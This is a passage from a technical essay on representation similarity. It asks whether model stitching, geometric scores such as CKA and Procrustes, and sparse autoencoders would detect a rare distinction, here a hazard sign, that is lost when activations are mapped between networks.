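Smith and colleagues think the stitches work because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, which a simple map can move to wherever the receiver gives the desired answer. Accuracy fell when they made the random clusters overlap by adding more noise. Stitching can also fail, as it did for a sender trained on photographs with scrambled textures, which reached at most 49.2% accuracy in the ImageNet receiver. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the sender's weak performance on its own task, which leaves its clusters less distinct.

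The experiments with colour patches and noise fall outside the setting Bansal and colleagues had in mind, because the receiver had never learned the task used to train the map. The experiment with matching colours and digits stays within that setting. Both networks could solve the test, which contained no images on which they would disagree, such as a 7 on a red background.

Images of that kind are a rare category with frequency zero in the test, so their term in the average loss is $0 \times L_c$, and the joined network could get every one of them wrong without changing its score. If one test image in 1,000 had a mismatched colour, a joined network that failed on all of these and no others would score 99.9%, still above a receiver that scores 99.0%. Its score would fall below the receiver's only if mismatched images made up more than 1% of the test.

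### A concept missing from the map's training data

Similar gaps can occur in systems that people use. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, consist of an image network and a language model joined by a small trained adapter, which is a representation map. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a model can fail to recognise a concept that both of its parts represent, if that concept is missing from the image-text pairs used to train the joined system.

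Part of their explanation is that a linear map can carry every concept to its proper place only if every linear relation among the sender's concept vectors also holds among the receiver's. Suppose the image network's vector for "zebra" equals its vector for "horse" plus its vector for "stripes". Any linear map must then send "zebra" to the sum of the points where it sends "horse" and "stripes". If the language model's vector for "zebra" is not the sum of its vectors for the other two, no linear map can get all three right, and training without zebras does not push the map to give up accuracy on "horse" or "stripes" to place "zebra" better.

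Gideoni and colleagues tested how well the two kinds of network agree on such relations, using analogies like "king is to queen as man is to woman" across 746 concepts. Text networks placed the right answer among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time, and image networks less than 45% of the time. The researchers conclude that no linear map between the two can preserve every concept. The evidence is weaker for maps from images to text, the direction that vision-language models use. An exact linear map requires relations that hold in the source network to hold in the target network too, and most of the mismatches they found are relations that hold for text but fail for images, which is clearer evidence against an exact map from text to images.

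### Task loss and unusual activations

Hernandez and colleagues had already found a reason for doubt in 2022. They joined every ordered pair of 16 small image classifiers at every combination of layers and found that a layer stitched well into almost every earlier layer of the receiving network, however far apart the two were. They had expected it to stitch well only into the corresponding layer and perhaps its neighbours. Untrained networks did not show this pattern, so the map was not powerful enough to solve the task alone.

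They proposed two explanations. A late layer may still hold everything needed to name the class, which is all the map has to pass on. Alternatively, the map may produce activations that never normally occur in the receiver but happen to give the right answer. They tried to confirm the second explanation by measuring how far the mapped activations lay from the expected ones, but the results were inconclusive.

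Balogh and Jelasity found clearer evidence for it. They trained ten copies each of a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a small transformer (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10. As a basic test, they checked whether each similarity measure rated a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network. The table shows how often each measure passed and how often it picked out the corresponding layer in a second network with a different random start.

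| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |

Balogh and Jelasity started task loss matching from the direct-matching solution, which for a layer paired with itself is a perfect copy. Training then moved the map away from that copy to gain accuracy, and other layers sometimes scored higher. They also trained a detector for each layer to recognise activations outside the layer's normal range. With task loss matching, the detector could often separate mapped activations from normal ones almost perfectly, even though the joined networks mostly had excellent accuracy. Direct matching gave mostly normal activations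 whenever similarity was high.

Direct matching is therefore the better measure of similarity in these tests, although the last column shows that it is not reliable for transformers. When scored by accuracy, it succeeded 11.85% of the time, compared with 8.3% for picking one of 12 layers at random. The tests covered only image classifiers, so it is an open question whether the same problems occur elsewhere.

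Balogh and Jelasity add that when task loss matching fails to connect two representations, the failure can still be evidence that they are not similar, because the method is so permissive. That holds only if the map was trained well. Mai and colleagues got 25.1% accuracy at a shallow cut by training a map on the task from a random start. When they first trained the map to reproduce the receiver's final features, accuracy at the same cut reached 51.7%. The two networks were the same in both cases, so the low score reflected the training.

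### Identically represented inputs

The colour experiments suggest instead testing whether two networks ignore the same things, as they should if they rely on the same information. Athanasiadis and colleagues built a version of stitching around that idea.

It uses the identically represented inputs described earlier. For each training image $x$, they adjust random noise over 200 steps into a second image $x'$ whose activations in the sender nearly match those of $x$:

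$$\frac{\|S(x')-S(x)\|}{\|S(x)\|}\le\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is a small tolerance. The two images need not look alike to a person or to another network.

The next step is to train the map on the new images, with the receiver's own response to them as the target. For the objective that copies the receiver's output, this gives

$$\min_T\;\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\ell\big(R(T(S(x'))),\,R(R_0(x'))\big)\big].$$

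The new image produces almost the same sender activation as the original, but the map's target, the receiver's response to the new image, may be very different. Suppose the sender classifies by colour and the receiver by shape. The new image then has the right colour but probably no recognisable digit, so the receiver's response has little to do with the original digit. The map learns to connect the sender's activation for a 7 with a more or less arbitrary response. If the receiver is insensitive to the same features as the sender, its responses to both images agree, and the map is much like the one ordinary stitching would produce.

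Finally, they test the joined network on ordinary images and compare its output with the receiver's original output. If $g$ and $h$ are the two lists of class probabilities for an image, the score is

$$\frac{g\cdot h}{\max(g\cdot g,\;h\cdot h)},$$

averaged over the test set. It equals 1 when the two lists are the same.

Ordinary stitching measures what Athanasiadis and colleagues call forward compatibility, which means that the receiver can use the mapped activations. Their method also requires backward compatibility, which means that inputs the sender treats as the same are also the same for the receiver. The method can't use true labels as the target, because the receiver's response would then play no part in training. As a check, they ran a version with true labels anyway. It behaved like ordinary stitching, which suggests that the artificial images still carry the information the sender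 uses to classify.

Four senders were stitched into the same CIFAR-10 classifier: the classifier itself, a copy trained from another random start, a network that had learned its features without labels, and a shortcut network trained on images with an added pixel whose colour gave away the class. The shortcut network scored only slightly above chance on images without the pixel. Ordinary stitching nevertheless found high similarity at deep cuts for all four senders, whichever objective was used. With identically represented inputs, similarity fell faster the more the sender differed from the receiver, and for the shortcut network it quickly dropped to chance.

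In a second test, they added the coloured pixels only when training the map, so neither network had seen them before. They then swapped the colours between classes in the test images, creating the cases of disagreement that the experiment with coloured digits lacked. If the joined network agreed with the receiver much less often after the swap, the map must have relied on the pixel. Ordinary stitching relied on it under every objective. The new method reduced the effect greatly, often to nearly zero.

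Adversarial training teaches a network to be robust to tiny image changes designed to cause mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity reported that robust and ordinary networks stitch together well. Athanasiadis and colleagues later used identically represented inputs and found differences between the two kinds of network that ordinary stitching had missed, even on unaltered images. Pairs of robust networks were the most similar.

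There is no independent measure of how similar two networks really are, so the method's main support is that its results match expectations in cases like the pixel-trained sender. In one basic check, on a larger transformer trained on 100 classes of photographs, the output-copying version failed to find the perfect map from the network to itself, which leaves the activations unchanged. The experiments covered only image classifiers.

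### Would either method catch a merged hazard sign?

Direct matching probably would not detect the loss of a rare category. Its pass rate in the table shows that it can distinguish layers, but layers differ in how they represent nearly every image. A map that drops the hazard sign can still reproduce 99.991% of the variance, as the least-squares example showed, so the distance between mapped and expected activations will barely change. A small fitting sample makes the problem worse. Balogh and Jelasity computed their direct-matching maps from 100 images. If hazard signs appear in one image in 1,000, a sample of that size has a 90% chance of containing none.

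A check for unusual activations would also miss this error, because a map that merges hazard signs with ordinary signs gives the receiver the normal activations of an ordinary sign.

Activations that match closely at the cut can still lead to different outputs. Mai and colleagues matched activations at shallow cuts to within a distance of about 0.001, but the receiver's later layers greatly amplified the remaining differences by the output. The same could happen to a rare category, with a small error in one coordinate determining whether the car brakes.

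Whether identically represented inputs would reveal the problem depends on where the sign was lost. Suppose the sender encodes the sign and the map drops it. The artificial version of a hazard-sign image then has nearly the same sender activation as the original, including the part that encodes the sign. Each artificial image replaces one original, so the category still makes up 0.1% of the training data. Training therefore puts as little pressure on the map to keep the sign as before, and dropping it can lower the average agreement by at most 0.1 percentage points.

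The method is better suited to a sender that never encoded the hazard sign, because it searches for differences that affect the receiver but not the sender. But the search starts from random noise, so it is unlikely to produce a hazard sign. A low score would show that the two networks ignore different things, but not whether hazard signs are among them. Even with a high score, there could still be a problem with hazard signs.

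One could aim the search at the category by starting from a photograph of a hazard sign and adjusting its pixels slightly so that the sender's activation matches the one for an ordinary sign. If the receiver's original network still brakes for the adjusted photograph, the sender has lost a distinction that the receiver uses. Athanasiadis and colleagues did not try this, and it requires someone to already suspect a problem with hazard signs.

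Scoring the joined network separately on each category would be more direct, but these studies mainly report averages. Most of their experiments also use datasets such as CIFAR-10, whose classes are about equally common, so there is no rare labelled class to lose. Rai and Ganguly had a physical reason to expect a shortfall and a score that magnified it, but they still found the affected jets only by listing the cases on which two networks disagreed.

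## Do geometric similarity scores register a missing rare distinction?

Stitching tests two networks by what the receiver does with mapped activations. To compute a geometric similarity score, researchers instead run the same inputs through both networks and measure how similar the two sets of activations are with a single number. They can also score a map by comparing the mapped activations with the receiver's original ones. Neuroscientists use these scores to compare networks with recordings from animal brains, and some of the best evidence about what the scores miss comes from that work.

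### Three scores

Let $X$ hold one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ hold the other network's activations on the same inputs. Subtract its average from every column. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks. Its linear version is

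$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each network defines a table, $XX^\top$ or $YY^\top$, of dot products between every pair of inputs, which records the inputs it treats as alike. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each written out as one long vector. It equals 1 when the tables match up to scale.

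The Procrustes distance rotates one cloud of points, reflecting it if that helps, until it lies as close as possible to the other, and then measures what is left:

$$\min_{Q\ \text{orthogonal}}\|X-YQ\|_F.$$

One can also express the result as an angle $\theta$ with

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The angular Procrustes score, $1-2\theta/\pi$, is 1 for a perfect match.

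Regression $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $X$ that the best linear map from $Y$ reproduces:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_B\|X-YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

Testing whether $Y$ lacks something that $X$ has requires predicting $X$ from $Y$, because a regression from $X$ to $Y$ can fit perfectly even when $Y$ lacks it. $R^2$ also stays the same under any invertible linear change to $Y$. If a map shrinks the hazard-sign coordinate to 8% of its size, the regression multiplies it back up and still scores 1. $R^2$ can therefore register an erased difference but not an attenuated one. CKA and Procrustes stay the same only under rotations, reflections and a change of overall scale, so they can register attenuation.

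### Deleting the hazard sign

Kornblith and colleagues rewrote CKA in terms of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\lambda'_j\,\langle u_i,u'_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance of $X$ along its $i$-th component, and the unit vector $u_i$ gives each input's position along that component. The primed symbols are the same quantities for $Y$. Each match between components therefore counts in proportion to the product of their variances.

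In the least-squares example, 100 common coordinates have variance 1 and the hazard-sign coordinate has variance 0.0090. If $Y$ is a copy of $X$ without that last coordinate, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100}{\sqrt{100+0.0090^2}\,\sqrt{100}}\approx 0.9999996.$$

The table gives the other scores for the same deletion, and how much smaller the drop becomes if hazard signs are ten times rarer.

| Score | Value after the deletion | Drop if signs are 10 times rarer |
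|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.9999996 | 100 times smaller |
| Regression $R^2$ | 0.99991 | 10 times smaller |
| Angular Procrustes | 0.994 | about 3 times smaller |

Deleting the hazard-sign coordinate would lower CKA to 0.99 only if hazard signs made up about 20% of the images. The ridge-fitted map, which weakens that coordinate without deleting it, gives almost exactly the same CKA as the deletion does.

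Of the three scores, only angular Procrustes drops enough that someone might notice. The drop would be hard to interpret, because adding random noise to each common coordinate, with a standard deviation 1% of the coordinate's own, lowers the score by the same amount.

Weighting by variance also makes CKA useful. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image network on CIFAR-10 and ran the layer-matching check that Balogh and Jelasity later applied to stitching. CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, and regression did so 45.4% of the time. Networks with different random starts shared mainly their high-variance directions, so a score that emphasizes those directions finds the right layer.

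Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) pairs directions in the two networks and averages their squared correlations without weighting them by variance. If noise replaces the hazard-sign coordinate, 100 of the 101 correlations are 1 and the last is close to 0. With enough data, the average is 0.990 however rare the sign is. But CCA also gives meaningless directions the same weight, and it found the right layer only 10.6% of the time. Like regression, it cannot register attenuation. Kornblith and colleagues also proved that any score unaffected by invertible linear changes becomes uninformative once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs.

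### Data built to score high

The hazard-sign calculation assumes very tidy activations. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) used real ones, from five sets of electrode recordings from monkeys. They started from random noise and adjusted it step by step until its similarity to a recording was close to 1. Along the way, they trained classifiers to read a task variable from the synthetic data, such as whether the monkey had to attend to colour or motion, or in which of eight directions it was reaching.

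A high score did not guarantee that the variable could be decoded as accurately as from the real recording. For the frontal eye field, a region involved in eye movements, classifiers trained on data optimised for CKA or plain regression did not reach the accuracy achieved on the real recording, even as the score approached 1. Ridge penalties and cross-validation did not reliably fix this for regression.

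The score that counted as good also varied by measure and dataset. Cloos and colleagues noted the score at which decoding accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to its level in the real data. On one dataset, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. For angular Procrustes, the threshold was about 0.5 on that dataset but above 0.8 for the frontal eye field recordings.

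The order in which the synthetic data captured the recording's principal components explains this. When two components had equal variance, the data captured both at about the same score. As the second component's variance shrank, data optimised for CKA or regression captured it only at very high scores, while data optimised for angular Procrustes captured it at much lower scores.

Cloos and colleagues derived the reason by replacing the $k$-th component of a dataset with noise of equal variance and comparing the result with the original:

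$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \cos\theta\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

CKA falls by the component's share of the squared variances, and $\cos\theta$ falls by its share of the variances. Converting the cosine to an angle makes Procrustes even more sensitive, because the angle changes steeply when the cosine is near 1. Both formulas fit all five datasets closely.

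Because an optimiser built the data to score high, these experiments show that data can score high despite this kind of difference, but not how often two trained networks do. Cloos and colleagues add that they cannot fully separate the behaviour of the scores from that of the optimiser. However, their task variables were not rare. Two equally common categories with the same gap as the hazard sign would produce about 250 times as much variance, and CKA would give their direction about 63,000 times as much weight.

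### The hazard sign as one task in an average

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, found an exact interpretation of CKA in terms of what one can read from the activations. A decoding task is a vector $z$ that assigns a target number to each of $M$ inputs. A linear readout predicts those numbers as $Xw$, with weights $w$ chosen to maximise

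$$\frac1M z^\top Xw-\frac b2\|w\|^2.$$

The first term rewards agreement with the target and the second penalises large weights. The solution is $w^*=X^\top z/(bM)$, and the same formula gives weights $v^*$ for $Y$. The dot product $\langle Xw^*,Yv^*\rangle$ measures how well the two readouts agree on the task. Harvey and colleagues averaged it over random tasks whose targets have equal variance and are uncorrelated between inputs, for example when a coin flip sets the target for each image. Normalising this average gives CKA.

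"Is this a hazard sign?" is one such task. When $Y$ lacks the hazard-sign coordinate, the two readouts for that task have a dot product of 0, the same as for two unrelated networks. But the task accounts for less than a millionth of the total over all tasks, because this penalty makes readouts smaller along directions with less variance.

One can change which tasks go into the average, and Harvey and colleagues give the formula for any distribution of targets. In the example, the hazard-sign task would need about 290,000 times the weight of an ordinary task to lower the score to 0.9.

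They also define a worst-case alignment, the lowest agreement on any single task. It seems suited to rare categories, but only if it is limited to tasks that the receiver performs. If every task is allowed, the worst case can never be above 0, even when a network is compared with itself, because every column of $X$ and $Y$ averages to zero and a target that is the same for all inputs therefore gives two readouts of zero.

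### How close to 1 is close enough?

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that near-perfect CKA forces a small Procrustes error, up to a change of overall scale. But when Cloos and colleagues optimised synthetic data to reach chosen pairs of scores, they found that a high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA but not the reverse. Both results are correct, and the constants in the theorem explain why they don't conflict.

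Let $c$ be the CKA between two networks, and let $K$ be the second network's table of dot products, divided by the number of inputs. The theorem limits the root-mean-square distance between the aligned activations to

$$(2r)^{1/4}\,\|K\|_F^{1/2}\,(1-c)^{1/4}.$$

Here $r$ is the rank of the difference between the two networks' tables after rescaling, which is roughly the number of directions in which they disagree. To see how strong this is, square it and divide by the second network's total variance:

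$$\text{relative squared error}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2r}{D}}\,\sqrt{1-c},\qquad D=\frac{(\operatorname{Tr}K)^2}{\|K\|_F^2}.$$

The participation ratio $D$ is the effective number of directions that hold the variance. The bound is weak when the networks differ in many directions but a few directions hold most of the variance.

Suppose each network has one direction with variance 100 and 200 directions with variance 1. The networks share the large direction, but their small directions are unrelated. CKA is $100^2/(100^2+200)\approx 0.98$, although two thirds of the variance in each network has no counterpart in the other. The angular Procrustes score is only 0.22. In the theorem, $r=400$ and $D\approx 8.8$, so the relative squared error can be at most 1.33, and this example reaches that bound. An error above 1 is worse than predicting the average activation for every input. To guarantee an error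 below 0.1 with the same $r$ and $D$, CKA would have to be about 0.9999.

Harvey and colleagues proved that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between readouts, but that the reverse holds only when the two networks' tables differ in few directions.

The hazard-sign example is a favourable case for the theorem, since its variance is spread evenly and the factor $\sqrt{2r/D}$ is only about 1.4. At a CKA of 0.9999996, the relative squared error is at most 0.0009. This bound is tight for the average, but it still allows an error ten times as large as the variance of the hazard-sign coordinate. CKA would have to be within about $4\times10^{-9}$ of 1 for the bound to rule out erasure.

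Yamins and Nayebi also give a faster rate, in which the error shrinks like $(1-c)^{1/2}$, but only if the nonzero variances stay above some fixed minimum. *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* (2018) shows that the smallest singular value of the activations affects both the upper and the lower bound on Procrustes error. The faster rate is most needed for rare categories but helps them least, because a rare category tends to have one of the smallest variances.

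Yamins and Nayebi conclude more broadly that the choice of metric matters little for networks that solve a hard task with no redundant units. Under those conditions, a linear match between adjacent layers forces the individual units to match as well. They define a task's difficulty at a layer as the smallest number of units the layer needs to reach a given loss. If that loss is an average, a rare category may not affect the difficulty. In the earlier calculation, perfect knowledge of the hazard sign lowered the average cross-entropy by at most 0.0079. If the permitted loss exceeds the best achievable loss by more than that, a network can do without a hazard-sign unit, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a match for it.

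A low CKA is not proof that a distinction is missing either. Yamins and Nayebi construct two networks that compute the same function from the same two features. One holds $M$ copies of the first feature and one of the second, and the other has the numbers reversed. An exact linear map connects them, yet their CKA is $2M/(M^2+1)$, or about 0.2 when $M = 10$. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise has a similar effect on otherwise identical representations.

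### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues go beyond the criticism about low-variance directions. They argue that geometric similarity scores measure what can be read from a whole population of units and leave out how the units are organised. They trained small networks on MNIST digits, 20 with ordinary training and 20 with an extra loss that pushed units to specialise in one digit. Accuracy was about 98.5% and CKA averaged 0.976 in both groups. Procrustes $R^2$ was 0.950 for the ordinary networks and 0.941 for the specialised ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

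The networks nevertheless behaved differently on unusual inputs. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks were 31.8% accurate and the specialised ones 28.2%. The gap is small and both groups did badly, so this is modest evidence of a practical difference. The internal differences were much clearer, as the specialised networks relied on more separate sets of units for each digit.

In a second experiment, Bertram and colleagues compared subsets of neurons from brain recordings with the full population. Scores based on correlation stayed high even when a subset covered only a few clusters of similar neurons. But the accuracy of a classifier that labels each input by its nearest neighbours fell from 0.80 to 0.20 in one dataset.

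The proposed remedy is to compare how neurons are arranged according to their responses, using Gromov-Wasserstein distance. This clearly separated the two groups of MNIST networks, with an average similarity of 0.958 for ordinary networks and 0.502 for specialised ones. It would probably not help with the hazard sign, because it also averages, over pairs of neurons, and only one coordinate in 101 carries the sign.

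### What a score would have to measure

A score that could answer the question would have to look at one category at a time and keep the scale at which the receiver reads the activations. In the example, the frozen policy reads a single direction $a$, the last coordinate. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_0$ be the receiver's average original activations on hazard-sign and common images, and let $\mu'_c$ and $\mu'_0$ be the averages after mapping. Then

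$$s_c=\frac{a\cdot(\mu'_c-\mu'_0)}{a\cdot(\mu_c-\mu_0)}$$

is the fraction of the original gap that reaches the policy. It is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 when the map deletes the coordinate and 0.08 for the ridge-fitted map. The policy needs about 0.5 to brake. The frequency of hazard signs doesn't appear in the formula, although it still affects which map training produces.

Scale matters even for a score aimed at the right task. A score that compared only the directions of Harvey and colleagues' hazard-sign readouts would give the ridge-fitted map a 1, because its readout points in the right direction. But that readout is too small for a policy with a fixed threshold.

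A real receiver rarely reads one fixed direction, so in practice the equivalent test is to compare the original and joined networks on hazard-sign images alone. Someone still has to choose that category, because the activations contain no information about which distinctions the goal depends on. A score computed from $X$ and $Y$ alone therefore can't take into account that losing a hazard sign matters more than losing a pigeon on a lamp post.

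## What happens to rare concepts when activations are rewritten as sparse features?

In a geometric score, a rare distinction is one faint direction among many. It could be easier to see with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features from a dictionary that can hold millions. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to study what a language model represents, and they hope each feature will stand for one concept a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A rare concept with its own feature would be easy to find, because the feature would be active only on the few inputs that contain the concept.

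The network has two layers. The encoder gives each feature $i$ a strength $f_i(x)$, and the decoder adds up the features' directions $d_i$ in proportion to their strengths:

$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+c_i),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\Big].$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The other term is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. TopK designs instead keep only the $K$ strongest features for each input.

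A sparse autoencoder is also a representation map, from a network layer back to itself, so a perfect one would leave every activation unchanged. In a language model, its loss is an average over tokens.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on a middle layer of the company's commercial language model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained part, up to 35%, could include many rare concepts, since the hazard sign in the least-squares example accounted for only 0.009% of the variance.

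### Two scores, both averaged over tokens

Researchers usually score a sparse autoencoder in two ways. They measure the reconstruction error, often as the share of variance explained, and they splice the reconstruction into the language model to see how well it still predicts the next token. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, define the second score, called loss recovered, as

$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0},$$

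where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's usual cross-entropy loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. A score of 1 means that the model predicts as well as before, on average.

Suppose a concept appears on one token in a million, and on those tokens the reconstruction is no better than replacing the activation with zeros. If zeros do about as much harm there as elsewhere, the score falls by about 0.000001. Jin and colleagues trained several designs five times each from different random starts, and the 95% confidence intervals for a related score were between ±0.0004 and ±0.0008. The effect of losing the concept would therefore be hundreds of times smaller than the uncertainty from training.

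That related score uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions move, and it also equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Most of the designs had a loss recovered of about 1 but a KL score of only about 0.96, so the average loss was about as good as before even though the predictions had changed.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* criticises the field for relying on these two proxies. It argues that, without measurable improvement on a useful real-world task, it is unclear whether researchers are making progress.

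### How common a concept must be to get a feature

To find features for particular concepts, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet described what each feature responded to, and a human rater judged whether a description specifically named the concept. The model could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

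To see what determined which concepts had features, they repeated the search for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. Common concepts almost always had a feature and rare ones mostly did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a feature was "consistently slightly lower than the inverse of the number of alive features":

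$$p_{50\%}\lesssim\frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}.$$

A feature counts as alive if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Alive | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | slightly below 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | slightly below 1 in 12 million |

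When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of alive features, the curves for the three autoencoders nearly coincided. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs about a billion alive features. Compute is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. If each feature needs a fixed number of examples, the steps also have to grow in proportion to the features, so reaching concepts ten times rarer would take about 100 times as much compute.

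The relation is clear but approximate. Searching for a concept's name gives false matches, such as the verb "lead" when the concept is the metal. The count of alive features is uncertain near the threshold of the largest dictionary, because a feature active on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of never activating in the sample. Templeton and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the frequency that matters is the one in the autoencoder's training data or in the language model's, because the two frequencies were very similar.

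### Why common concepts come first

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, built a simple model that gives this order. They assume that each activation is a sum of concepts, that concept $i$ is present on a small fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and that different concepts lie in perpendicular directions. Each learned feature responds to a single concept. If the autoencoder assigns $n_i$ of its $N$ features to concept $i$, the average loss is

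$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=N,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss from concept $i$ on an input that contains it. This is the same frequency-weighted sum as for other maps, with a limit on the number of features.

In the simplest case, a concept is either absent or present with size 1. Without a feature, it adds an error of 1 whenever it occurs. With a feature, the reconstruction is perfect and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ remains. A feature for concept $i$ therefore lowers the average loss by

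$$p_i(1-\lambda).$$

The factor $1-\lambda$ is the same for every concept, so the best dictionary of $N$ features covers the $N$ most frequent concepts.

Michaud and colleagues assume that frequencies follow a power law, $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $i$ is the concept's rank. The loss that more features could still remove is then

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i>N}p_i\;\propto\;N^{-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, doubling the dictionary cuts this part of the loss by 29%. The curve is smooth, like the scaling curves measured on real autoencoders, and it does not show which concepts are still missing.

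A rare concept that gets its own feature is preserved better than under the ridge penalty. The sparsity penalty applies only when the feature is active, so the penalty and the benefit shrink in proportion as the concept becomes rarer. In the hazard-sign example, a feature carrying only the last coordinate would output $3-\lambda/2$, or 2.95 with a penalty of 0.1, however rare the sign was. The ridge penalty reduced the same gap to 0.25. In this model, a rare concept's main problem is competition for a limited number of features.

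### When common concepts use up the dictionary

Some concepts, called feature manifolds, have activations that fill a curve or surface, such as a circle, instead of lying along a single direction. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added features, because each feature could cover a shorter arc. A common manifold can therefore use many features that would otherwise go to rarer concepts.

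One model of this lets the loss from each concept fall as $L(n)=n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of features the concept has. Adding one more feature then lowers the average loss by about $\beta\,p\,n^{-(1+\beta)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of tokens on which the concept appears. Suppose a manifold is present on 10% of tokens and has 1,000 features, with $\beta=0.05$. Its next feature lowers the average loss by about 0.0000035. Giving that feature to a simple concept that appears on fewer than about 3.5 tokens in a million would lower the loss by less, so the manifold gets the feature.

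The outcome in large dictionaries depends on whether $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is smaller. Combining the paper's formula for the number of concepts learned with the power law for frequencies gives the last row of the table.

| | If $\alpha<\beta$ | If $\beta<\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $N^{-\alpha}$ | $N^{-\beta}$ |
| Concepts with at least one feature | $N$ | $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |
| Frequency of the rarest concept learned | $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ | $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ |

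If $\beta$ is smaller, a growing share of the dictionary goes to common manifolds. In a simulation with $\alpha=0.5$, where only the most frequent concept was a manifold and its $\beta$ was much smaller, an autoencoder with 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts. Under that power law, the rarest concept it learned was about 190 times as common as the rarest one it could have learned with one feature per concept.

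Templeton and colleagues found a threshold that falls roughly as $N^{-1}$. Both versions of the last row match this if the smaller exponent is close to 0, so we can't tell from the threshold whether real dictionaries are using up their features on manifolds.

Michaud and colleagues also leave the question open. They measured how often the features of two autoencoders for Google's Gemma model are active, and found that frequency falls with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They take these slopes to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But under their own power law the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so both slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, which would put these autoencoders in the harmless case. However, these are the frequencies of learned features, which may not match those of the underlying concepts.

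Michaud and colleagues' best evidence against the problem comes from the shape of the manifolds. The loss kept falling past 10,000 features only on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre. When that distance varied, which they think is more realistic, the loss stopped improving after about two features per dimension.

### A missing feature and missing information

Templeton and colleagues warn that a concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, a feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York State" together identify New York City. Later layers receive the sum of the features, so they may not need a separate feature for the city.

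Such combinations distinguish concepts only if each concept has a different one. If two London boroughs activate the same features at the same strengths, the rewrite erases the difference between them. If the strengths differ only slightly, the rewrite may shrink that difference.

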